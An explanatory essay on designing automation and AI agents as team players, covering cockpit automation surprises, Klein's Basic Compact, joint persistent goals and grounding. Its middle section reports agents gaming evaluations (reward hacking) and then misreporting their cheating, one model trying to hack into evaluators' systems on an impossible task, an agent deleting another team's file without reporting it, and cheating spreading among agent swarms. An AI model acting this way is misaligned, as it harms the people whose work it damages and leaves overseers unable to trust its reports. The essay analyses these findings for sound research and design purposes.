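# Making automation a team player: what joint activity requires of people and machines

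## What problem was automation as a "team player" meant to solve?

Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment that suits them. Since the 1990s, a group of researchers in this field has argued that a machine that shares work with people must coordinate with them as well as do its own part of the job well. People must be able to see what it is doing, foresee what it will do next and change its course. The researchers call such a machine a "team player". The idea came out of studies of airliner cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s, and its best-known form comes from two texts that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues wrote in 2004. Designers now face the same demands with AI assistants, which answer or draft in conversation, and with AI agents, which also use tools to act over many steps.

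### Function allocation and the substitution myth

In the older approach to automation, called function allocation, the designer decides which of a system's tasks go to the person and which to the machine. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, laid its foundation in 1951 as editor of a report on air navigation and traffic control, which contains a list of eleven statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list in full. Fitts and his nine co-authors wrote that people appeared to be better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and applying great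 force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Such lists were later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". On a literal reading, the designer automates whatever the machine does better and leaves the rest to the operator.

Fitts and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not foresee future machines, and that cost, training and the upkeep of operators' skills might also matter. Today, several abilities in the human column, including the perception of patterns, would have to move to the machine column. But updating the list would not resolve the main objection to it.

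The problem was the assumption that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else unchanged. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who researched cockpit automation, named this the "substitution myth" in 1997. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that dividing tasks between people and machines cannot work as a method because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation changes what people do, and they have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker and Woods thought the more pressing question was "How do we make them get along together?"

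*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a five-year-old who helps by doing the dishes. The adult washes less but watches more, so the total effort does not necessarily fall. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the industrial equivalent in 1983. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), her first irony of automation was that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. A person who supervises automation needs enough skill to recognise that something is going wrong and to take over when it does.

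Aviation researchers saw the same change in airliners. In 1980, Wiener and Curry wrote in *Flight-Deck Automation* that microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many of the pilot's functions, and that the open question was whether designers should. Some years later, Wiener reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new cockpits demanded less physical work but much more planning, monitoring and choosing among alternatives, and that they made new and more serious kinds of error possible. Wiener also reported that the equipment was highly reliable and worked as advertised, so faulty machines cannot explain the new difficulties.

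The Fitts list still has defenders, including de Winter and Dodou. They think it holds as a scientific theory of which functions end up automated. In their view, functions are automated when machines surpass people at them, and there is no sense in automating them otherwise. They consider it unrealistic to expect one simple model to cover every variable that critics have raised. Much of this is compatible with the criticism. A machine's better performance may well explain why an airline or a factory automates a task, but a designer cannot infer from it what the remaining person will have to know, watch and do afterwards. The work on team players is about that remaining person.

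The assumption has also persisted since the cockpit studies. In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) finds it central to how the software industry has introduced automation. According to Nash, designers tend to imagine the outcomes they want, such as lower workload or higher accuracy, and to expect only those outcomes.

### Automation surprises

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The classic reports came from pilots. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) presented a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener also remarked that the flight management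 system, the computer that guides the aircraft along a programmed route, often baffled pilots, who wondered what it was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next.

About a decade after Wiener's survey, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed 757 and 767 pilots at a different US airline and compared the answers with his in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. Pilots with more experience of automation felt more comfortable with it, but attitudes among pilots as a whole had remained remarkably stable. This suggests that Wiener's findings were not due only to the aircraft being new. A survey of attitudes cannot show how often surprises happen, so researchers had to watch crews at work to find out.

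*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combines simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. The pilots added questions to Wiener's three, such as "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" A mode is a system configuration that determines how the system interprets an input, so the same entry can have different effects in different modes.

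In their account, a surprise begins when a pilot makes an entry that would be right in another mode, or when the system changes mode by itself on the basis of its sensors and internal logic. The crew then has a mistaken expectation of what the automation will do. The displays seldom reveal the mistake, so crews mostly discover it when the aircraft behaves oddly, for example when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through an altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprise to be greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour.

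The breakdowns were plain to see in full simulations of a flight, and Sarter and Woods later reproduced one kind in an experiment with experienced airline pilots. In ordinary operations they happened occasionally and usually had no significant consequences, because crews and airlines had learned to compensate with policies, workarounds and warnings to one another. Some training managers thought the most important thing to learn about the automation was when to switch it off. But the breakdowns contributed significantly to a small number of near misses and accidents. These tended to follow a pattern that Woods and Sarter call "going sour", in which a minor, recoverable event grows into an emergency through a series of misjudgments and miscommunications between the crew and the automation.

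Woods and Sarter described such accidents as failures of coordination within a single system made up of people and machines. A mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes, so they saw little point in assigning it to either side alone. Investigations usually ended in one of two verdicts, and they accepted neither. Designers tended to say that the equipment had performed as designed and the human behaviour had been erratic, while some human factors specialists blamed too much automation. Woods and Sarter also warned against simply replacing "pilot error" with "designer error".

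Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that many joint systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with machines that communicate and cooperate badly. To improve coordination, they asked designers to build in two properties from the start, observability and directability. Observability is how well partners can see and interpret a party's state, intentions and knowledge. Directability is one party's ability to change what another is doing as conditions and priorities change.

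A display can contain the right data and still provide little observability. Woods and Sarter give the example of the small mode labels on the pilot's main display, where one pilot told them changes can sneak in unless you stare at it. Seeing the problem also doesn't help much if the only available response is to switch the automation off. The user then takes back the whole task without the machine's help, often while the situation is getting worse.

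### Clark's account of joint activity

Observability and directability are requirements for machines. Klein and colleagues turned to Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, for a theory of what coordination requires of everyone involved. In Clark's definition, participants in a joint activity coordinate to pursue goals they believe they share, and they manage the activity through joint commitments. His main example was conversation, in which two people have to follow each other while preparing their own remarks, take turns at suitable moments and make sure that each has understood, generally without a script or leader. Klein and colleagues considered conversation to be, in many ways, a microcosm of coordination.

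They also cautioned that any single analogy can mislead. Conversation is a poor guide to work that needs exact timing, a rehearsed plan or orders from a leader. They therefore studied relay races, where two runners must pass a baton at close to full speed within a limited stretch of track; driving in traffic, where strangers who will probably never meet depend on one another's signals; and high school football coaching, where players must understand and follow directives.

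Drivers on a highway have no common goal, except perhaps self-protection, and are in no sense a team. Yet they coordinate, and the results are sometimes fatal when they fail to. Because of this case, Klein and colleagues stopped treating a common goal as necessary for joint activity, although it appears in Clark's definition and in one Klein had offered in 2001. They proposed that it is enough for the parties to relax some of their own goals so they can work together, because each of them benefits from doing so.

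Under the two remaining criteria, joint activity is an extended set of actions by parties who intend to work together and whose actions depend on each other. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet, because neither affects what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves have also worked in parallel.

The criterion of interdependence limits which machines the theory applies to. A program has little need to be a team player if it does a self-contained job and nobody needs to know its progress until it has finished. The criterion of intention is harder to apply to machines because it is doubtful whether they intend anything, and critics of the word "teammate" raise this objection.

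### Four requirements and ten challenges

Klein wrote *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* with Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods. The manuscript dates from June 2004 and was published in 2005 as a chapter in a book on organizational simulation. At the end of 2004, the same four and Robert Hoffman published a short article that adapted the chapter for people who build intelligent systems. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored both.

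The 2004 article lists four requirements for joint activity:

- The parties enter into a Basic Compact, an agreement (often tacit) to support coordination, adjust their own goals to the joint ones, repair misunderstandings and signal withdrawal, an idea with roots in the formal theory of joint intention.
- They are mutually predictable, which means that each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan its own.
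- They are mutually directable, so that each can change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and take each other to share, by a continuing process of checking and repair that psychologists call grounding.

The chapter instead treats the Basic Compact as the foundation for the other three requirements, which are common ground, directability and "interpredictability", its word for mutual predictability. If the four requirements are side by side, an evaluator can grade a machine on each and add up the results, but if the Compact comes first, the parties owe each other the other three because they have agreed to work together. A machine that cannot make such an agreement might still behave predictably, but its partners would have less reason to count on it when circumstances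 change.

The chapter sets out six requirements for a machine to be a team player, and the article expands these into ten challenges. The authors meant them as a blueprint for design and evaluation, and as a warning about how technology can disrupt coordination. They drew on case studies and earlier research into teams, cockpits and software agents. Neither text reports a test of the whole set.

Some challenges relate to more than one requirement. Goal negotiation, for instance, relates to directability and is also part of the Basic Compact, under which the parties agree to adjust their goals. The last challenge concerns coordination costs, the time and effort the parties spend on working together rather than on the task itself.

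| Challenge | What the machine must do | Requirement it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter into a Basic Compact and help to maintain common ground | Basic Compact |
| 2 | Model the other participants' intentions and actions | Mutual predictability |
| 3 | Act predictably and predict what others will do | Mutual predictability |
| 4 | Accept direction | Directability |
| 5 | Make its status and intentions obvious | Mutual predictability |
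| 6 | Observe and interpret others' signals | Mutual predictability |
| 7 | Negotiate goals when the situation changes | Directability, Basic Compact |
| 8 | Plan collaboratively and keep plans open to revision | Directability |
| 9 | Help to direct attention to what matters | Common ground |
| 10 | Help to keep coordination costs down | Basic Compact |

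## What is the Basic Compact, and can an AI agent keep one?

Klein and colleagues illustrated the Basic Compact with an example from a formal theory that the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed around 1990. The theory defines what it means for agents, which may be people, programs or robots, to act together. It is stricter than the Compact and specifies exactly when one partner must tell the other something, which makes it useful for judging machines.

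### Joint persistent goals

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but nobody would call this teamwork. When drivers decide to travel somewhere as a convoy, they appear to act more like a single agent with its own goals and intentions. The theory tries to define what the convoy has that ordinary traffic lacks.

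A person has a persistent goal to bring about some state of affairs, *p*, if she believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting it until she believes that it is true, that it never will be, or that it no longer matters. *p* no longer matters to her if she comes to believe that a second statement, *q*, which is her reason for wanting *p*, is false.

Extending this to a pair takes more than treating them as one agent and replacing belief with mutual belief, in which each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) explained why in *On Acting Together*. Suppose one partner privately discovers that *p* is impossible. She has to drop the goal, so the two no longer share it. But the definition requires the shared goal to last until both know it is impossible, and her partner doesn't yet. The definition therefore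 works only if neither partner can ever learn anything privately. Letting the commitment end as soon as mutual belief ends would be no better, because any uncertainty about the other partner would then end it.

They solved the problem with what they called a weak goal. In the later version of the theory, a team member has a weak goal to achieve *p* if she wants *p* in the ordinary way, or if she has privately concluded that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and now has the goal of making the whole team aware of it. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, sets out the three conditions for a joint persistent goal:

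1. All the team members mutually believe that *p* is currently false.
2. They mutually know that they all want *p* to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each of them will hold *p* as a weak goal until they mutually know that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

Wilsker (1996), in *A Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration Theories*, gives the definition in logical notation. Without the symbols for the individual agents, it reads:

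JPG(*p*, *q*) = MB(¬*p*) ∧ MG(*p*) ∧ MK(UNTIL [MB(*p*) ∨ MB(□¬*p*) ∨ MB(¬*q*)] WMG(*p*))

MB stands for mutual belief, MG for mutual goal, MK for mutual knowledge and WMG for the mutual belief that each party has the weak goal. The expression □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. Wilsker found two important differences from the 1990 version. The earlier weak goal had no clause for irrelevance, so a partner who decided that the goal no longer mattered could leave without telling anyone. The earlier definition also lacked the MK term, so partners did not have to know that they were both bound in this way, and one might doubt the other's commitment after any unexplained move.

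Under the third condition, a partner who learns that the goal *p* is finished no longer has to pursue it, but she remains committed to making its status known until she has done so. Levesque and colleagues compared this to a contract, in which a party has to do the work and also be prepared to show the other that it is done. They thought this was why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables.

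### Alice and Bob drive home

Klein and colleagues used a simplified version of the convoy. Bob wants to drive home after a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so Bob can follow her until he recognises where he is.

Suppose Bob is following Alice's car, each intends only to do their own part, and both know this. Levesque and colleagues showed that these individual intentions aren't enough to make a convoy, even if both drivers are considerate. When Alice makes a turn, Bob may conclude that she can no longer lead him and make other plans. If Bob pulls over with car trouble, Alice may assume that he now knows the way and drive on. Bob can foresee this, so he may be reluctant to pull over at all.

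Now suppose that Alice and Bob have a joint persistent goal, where *p* is that Alice has led and Bob has followed until Bob knows his way. There are three ways for the goal to end:

- **Achieved:** Bob recognises a street near his home. He can't just turn off, because he has to let Alice know first, perhaps by flashing his headlights.
- **Impossible:** Alice realises that she was mistaken about where Bob lives. She may stop leading him, but she has to tell him why instead of speeding away.
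- **Irrelevant:** Bob decides to spend the night with a friend who lives along the route. Under the 1991 definition he has to tell Alice, whereas under the 1990 definition he could simply disappear.

Alice and Bob both assume the convoy is still on until one of them signals otherwise. Bob keeps following through unfamiliar side streets even if he suspects Alice is lost, because he can count on her to tell him. Levesque and colleagues argued that the whole project would collapse if each party quit at the first doubt, though they admitted it may seem odd to keep working towards a goal that one's partner may already have given up. They compared this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people both end up worse off when each makes the choice that looks best individually.

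The theory has a weakness when partners distrust each other. If Bob suspects that Alice doesn't share the goal, there is no joint commitment, even if Alice thinks there is. Levesque and colleagues noted that this is why treaties usually depend on verification. They also acknowledged that their theory gives no criteria for recognising a true commitment or avoiding deception, which is a serious limitation for anyone deciding whether to rely on a machine's report.

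Guy Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, thought the definitions were too far from real implementation and could not see what they added to the everyday idea of acting together. Tambe's work with simulated helicopter pilots partly answers this complaint. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, the pilots followed coordination plans that programmers had written for particular situations, and repeatedly failed. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle the company was trying to avoid but told nobody, so the others planned an unnecessary detour.

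Tambe replaced many of the special plans with about 300 general rules, based largely on joint persistent goals, and used them for three different teams. A commander who followed these rules would have told the company that the engagement was over. But for simplicity, the formal theory assumes that a partner can always get the message through. In another exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report. A partner who can no longer communicate cannot give notice, so Tambe's pilots also monitored one another.

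### The terms of the Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues kept the duty to tell one's partners before leaving but relaxed most of the other conditions so that the Compact would fit ordinary human coordination.

| Term | Joint persistent goal | Basic Compact |
|---|---|---|
| How it begins | The parties establish mutual belief, typically by a request and a confirmation | Usually tacitly |
| Goals | One goal that all the parties share | Shared or individual goals; parties relax some short-term goals of their own |
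| Strength | It either holds or does not | It can be stronger or weaker |
| How it lasts | Until all know that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant | Through continual renewal |
| Leaving | Make the status of the goal known to all | Signal to the others before dropping out |
| Misunderstandings | No separate duty | Detect and repair them |

The largest change is that the parties need not share a goal. Klein and colleagues could therefore count even drivers in traffic as having a Basic Compact, which is to follow the rules of the road. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, are closer to Cohen and Levesque. They do not regard a self-driving car and the people around it as a team, although they think some of the early theory still applies. The looser definition seems more useful for AI agents, since we can apply it without deciding whether a program shares its user's goals.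 The test is whether the program will give up something, such as the quickest way to finish, when the joint work requires it. Alice does this in the convoy when she slows down, pays closer attention and refuses a shorter route that would be harder to follow.

A compact can be tacit, even in unlikely cases. Runners enter one by joining a relay team, and two people arguing angrily keep one as long as both want the argument to continue. But each party still needs to be reasonably confident that the other has accepted it. If a friend tells Alice that Bob will be following her, and Bob doesn't know whether she agreed, the earlier confusions can return. Klein and colleagues concluded that a compact is difficult to arrange by proxy. People who use AI agents are often in Bob's position. The developer has decided through training, and sometimes in a published code of behaviour, what the agent should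 do when it can't finish a task, but the user may never have discussed this with the agent.

Compacts also vary in strength. Klein and colleagues gave the example of international peacekeeping missions, whose members may struggle to maintain a compact because they are separated by distance and culture. Some such teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they can't manage complex interactions. For the same reason, it may make sense to give simpler, more self-contained work to a machine that can keep only a weak compact.

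The parties renew the Compact through small acts, such as acknowledging a message, restating what they took it to mean and showing they are ready for the next step. If these acts stop, one party may reasonably wonder whether the other is still committed.

### Leaving with and without a signal

A party may leave a compact for good reasons. Klein and colleagues described a driver who is rushing someone to hospital and can't follow all the usual rules. The driver switches on the hazard lights to warn others that the car's movements are now less predictable and that some of the rules are temporarily suspended, so that they can adjust.

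When someone leaves a joint activity without signaling, the others keep planning around a contribution that will never come. If Bob leaves the convoy without telling Alice, she may turn back to look for him when he is already on another road. Tambe's commander endangered the rest of the company in the same way.

In 2004, the five researchers who proposed the ten challenges wanted agents to be able to signal when they were unable or unwilling to take full part in an activity. Software agents could already do some of this among themselves, since general models of teamwork typically required a failing agent to notify the others. But the researchers also wanted agents to understand and accept the joint goals, their own roles and the need to maintain common ground. They thought no automation then available or expected soon could fully enter into the kind of compact people make with each other.

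They could imagine a diminished version, in which an agent would be a team member as a young child or a novice can be. It would interpret language and events too literally, anticipate poorly, miss nuance and have trouble attending to important parts of the interaction. Some of this comparison is now out of date. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that recent models have made agents better at interpreting instructions and explaining themselves, but add that fluent interaction doesn't by itself establish shared understanding or appropriate delegation. A present-day agent can sound much more competent than a child and still not reliably admit that it has failed.

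### Do AI agents admit that they have failed?

It is hard to observe whether an agent "accepts" a joint goal, but easier to observe whether it tells its user that it can't do a task or reports success that it hasn't achieved. Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on reward hacking, in which an agent passes the checks on a task while violating the task's intent. If the agent then presents the result as finished work, it damages the Compact more than silent withdrawal would, because it has abandoned the real goal and also signalled that it achieved it.

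In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence on this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking into a simulated computer environment. The model may attack only certain systems and must follow set rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against the rules, and used another language model to look for such actions in the records of each run.

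Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts.

One of the tasks was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly, so it accidentally tested whether a model would report that a goal could not be achieved. Instead, the model kept trying to cheat, and wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but it did no damage and no information leaked. The duty to report impossibility is meant to stop agents from treating an impossible task as an obstacle to get around. This case shows how much can go wrong when an agent does so, though a single case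 can't show how common such behaviour is.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed, which AISI thought might be a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. These findings bear more directly on the Compact than the cheating rates do, because the Compact calls for notice without being asked, and these models did not reliably give an accurate account even when asked directly. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results.

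More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two recent Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

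Such large differences, including among models from one company, suggest that difficult work doesn't inevitably lead agents to cheat. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thought that training methods had a substantial influence. Its percentages aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the two organisations used different tasks and definitions.

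One of Gray Swan's examples would count as a breach of the Compact even if nobody called it cheating. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent put its own short-term goal ahead of the other team's work and gave that team no chance to recover.

Agents can also undermine one another's commitments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. This figure needs some caution because an agent could have thought that passing the tests was the goal. Such a misunderstanding is less likely to explain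 the later results. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated alone. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Klein and colleagues described precedent as one way partners coordinate: what a team accepts early on tends to become its standard for the rest of the activity. Vaid's agents seem to have followed precedent very readily, even when it was bad. This is a practical reason to renew a compact during the activity, since an agent that kept to its task at the start may stop after seeing a teammate get away with a shortcut.

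An assistant also fails at the same duty, though less dramatically, when it doesn't know an answer and gives a plausible guess instead of saying so. Mirsky and colleagues warn that language-based agents can express confidence without having shown competence, and that users may rely on errors because the agent stated them confidently. A guess that looks like any other answer gives the user no sign that the assistant couldn't do what they asked.

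These studies mostly count forbidden shortcuts, and none was designed to measure a compact. An agent could avoid every shortcut and still stop halfway without explanation. A more direct test would give agents a mixture of possible and impossible tasks and record how soon they reported the impossible ones. It would also have to count false alarms, or an agent that gave up on everything would get a perfect score. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a useful model. Efroni planted detectable shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program could identify cheating without relying on the judgment of a person or another language model. If testers deliberately made some tasks impossible, they would likewise know in advance that any report of success on those tasks was false.

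### Is it enough to behave as if there were a compact?

Suppose an agent always told its user when it had failed, changed its plan or caused a problem for someone else. Theories of joint action differ on whether it would be keeping a compact or only behaving as though it had one.

For Cohen and Levesque, a joint commitment consists of certain beliefs and goals, and they meant the theory to apply to machines. Tambe's pilots had explicit records of their team's goals and of what they thought the team believed, so they at least came close to meeting this definition. Other theorists think this account is incomplete. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* describes the views of the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Margaret Gilbert, who hold that agreements, and the obligations that follow from them, are central to what makes an activity a group's own. On this view, a partner gives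 notice because they owe it to the others. If an AI agent can't owe anybody anything, a user has no compact with it, however well it behaves, and would have to hold the company that built or deployed it responsible instead.

The comparison with a young child suggests that there may be a middle ground between these positions. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* points out that the leading theories explain shared action in terms of commitments to plans. Small children and some animals lack such intentions but are clearly capable of sophisticated social interaction. Klein and colleagues also thought that animals take part in simple joint activities through signals and displays. A limited compact may therefore be possible without the full set of human intentions and obligations. This doesn't show that an AI agent can have one, since a child and a language model may lack adult commitments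 for different reasons.

Reliable behaviour would provide much of what people want from a compact, but it is hard to know how far that reliability will extend. People rely on a partner's commitment most when something unplanned happens, and a test can only show what an agent did in situations the testers thought of. In Vaid's experiments, agents that behaved well alone behaved very differently after seeing one cheat that had been accepted. A low cheating rate is a good reason to prefer one agent over another, but not yet a good reason to stop checking its work.

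Mirsky and colleagues note that connecting agents and tools does not settle who is responsible for each part of a job, which commitments the parties share, or how the plan should change when one of them can't meet an obligation. They propose that the coordinating software around the model track responsibilities and outstanding commitments along with the task's progress. A failure would then lead the parties to coordinate, instead of just triggering another request to the model. The user could learn of a missed obligation even if the model never mentioned it, as long as the software could detect the failure.

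## How do partners build common ground, and do AI assistants do their share?

Partners who keep the Basic Compact also agree to maintain common ground and to repair it when it fails. Common ground lets them be brief. In an example from Klein and colleagues, a relay runner coming up behind a teammate calls out "stick", and the teammate knows without an explanation to reach back for the baton. Someone who types a one-line request to an AI agent also relies on common ground, but may have little idea how much of it the agent shares.

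### How people ground what they say

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divided each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She isn't sure about the end of the question, so she says "have a car?" He confirms, and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argued that Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she understood it.

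People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming it unless someone objects. This evidence may be an acknowledgment such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a reply that fits what they said. A fitting reply shows understanding and also moves the conversation on, so the partners don't have to keep acknowledging each other's acknowledgments.

Under the grounding criterion, both partners must believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. How much evidence they need for this depends on what they are doing. A nod may be enough for gossip, but when British telephone operators read out a number, callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time, because a single wrong digit would make the number useless.

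Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort holds that people in a conversation try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. It replaced the older view that speakers should produce a clear, complete utterance with as little effort as possible. It often takes less work to say something rough and let the partner help than to compose a perfect sentence alone. A speaker who is unsure of a name, for instance, can offer a guess in a questioning tone and wait for a correction.

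Between people, a vague request can be an efficient way to begin, since the speaker expects the listener to ask about anything that is missing. It is a poor strategy with an AI assistant that doesn't ask.

The medium also changes how much work grounding takes. Clark and Brennan compared media by eight features:

| Feature | Meaning | Face to face | Telephone | Keyboard conference | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
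| Copresence | Both are in the same surroundings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives a message roughly as the other produces it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sequentiality | Their turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
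| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over earlier messages | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can revise a message privately before sending it | No | No | No | Yes |

When a medium lacks a feature, some ways of grounding take more effort. A listener on the telephone can say "okay" at the right moment, but someone typing the same word may interrupt the other typist. When changing speakers is hard, people try to do more in each turn. Relying on the other person to repair a misunderstanding by email takes a lot of effort, so writers take more care before they send.

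A chat with an assistant resembles a keyboard conference, and questions take fairly little effort. Giving an agent an hour-long job is more like sending an email. A misunderstanding that one question could have cleared up may waste the whole hour, so it matters more that the user writes a careful request and that the agent asks early.

### What partners share, and how far a message gets

Klein and colleagues followed Clark in dividing common ground into three parts:

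- **What the parties bring:** general knowledge, the conventions of the task, and what they know about each other's background and habits.
- **What has happened so far:** the history of the activity, including the precedents they have set and the options they have lost. A surgeon cannot uncut tissue, and a newcomer to the operation needs to know what has been cut.
- **The current state:** what the situation itself shows, often with the help of props, such as the pieces on a chessboard.

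Partners can know different things, and those differences can even improve their work if they make the effort to reconcile them. But each needs some idea of the others' roles, skills, goals and circumstances, such as how tired or rushed they are. In 2004, a web mapping service could offer the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the driver already knows of the area and which landmarks she would recognise.

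It isn't enough for two people to happen to believe the same thing. Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common ground*, held that they need a shared basis for it. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* that meets three conditions:

1. Every member of the group has information that *b* holds.
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has this information.
3. *b* indicates to every member that *p*.

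Clark's example is a father and son looking at a conch shell on a beach. The scene is the basis for their common ground, because each can tell from it that there is a shell and that the other can see it too.

This definition was partly an answer to critics who thought common ground was psychologically impossible because it would require partners to hold an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Clark agreed that nobody could hold such a series in mind, but the three conditions don't require one.

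Nobody can inspect common ground directly, so each person acts on their own belief about what is shared, and the two beliefs may differ. If the father thinks they both believe the shell is a snail's, and the son thinks they both believe it is a conch, neither will notice the mismatch until one of them says something odd.

Clark's joint action ladder describes how far a message has got. Klein and colleagues explain it with an email from one co-author to another, who has to climb four rungs:

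1. **Attend:** notice that the email has arrived.
2. **Perceive:** read what it says.
3. **Understand:** grasp what the sender meant.
4. **Act:** do something about it, which may include telling the sender how far he has got.

Inferences down the ladder are usually safe. If the co-author replies that he is free tomorrow afternoon for the call, he must have received and read the email. Inferences up the ladder are very risky, since a sent email may still be unread, and a reader may have misunderstood it. People make these inferences anyway because they would get little done if they checked every message.

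AI agents make it harder to judge whether a request was understood. An agent nearly always acts on a request, which shows that it processed the words. But if the request had several reasonable meanings, the user has to look at what the agent did to find out which one it acted on.

### The Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown

Klein and colleagues found one kind of failure so often that they called it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. In their main example, Gary had given a presentation in Scotland, and the organisers of an event in Vienna wanted the same one. He couldn't go, so his colleague Dave agreed to give it, and Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation. She sent the slides. Gary had also wanted her to send the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate text file, but Veronica didn't consider a text file a presentation.

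The breakdown has four steps. The right-hand column applies them to an invented case in which a developer asks a coding agent to clear old accounts out of a customer database. On her team, "clear" has always meant copying the records to an archive before deleting them.

| Step | Vienna | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A believes that B knows something | Gary believes Veronica knows that the handouts are part of the presentation | The developer believes the agent knows that it must archive the records first |
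| 2. B doesn't know it, and doesn't know that she is supposed to | Veronica thinks the slides are all Dave needs | The agent has no information about the archive, and the request looks complete |
| 3. B therefore doesn't ask | Veronica sends the slides | The agent deletes the accounts |
| 4. A takes the silence as confirmation | Gary assumes that Dave has everything | The developer assumes that the agent followed the usual procedure |

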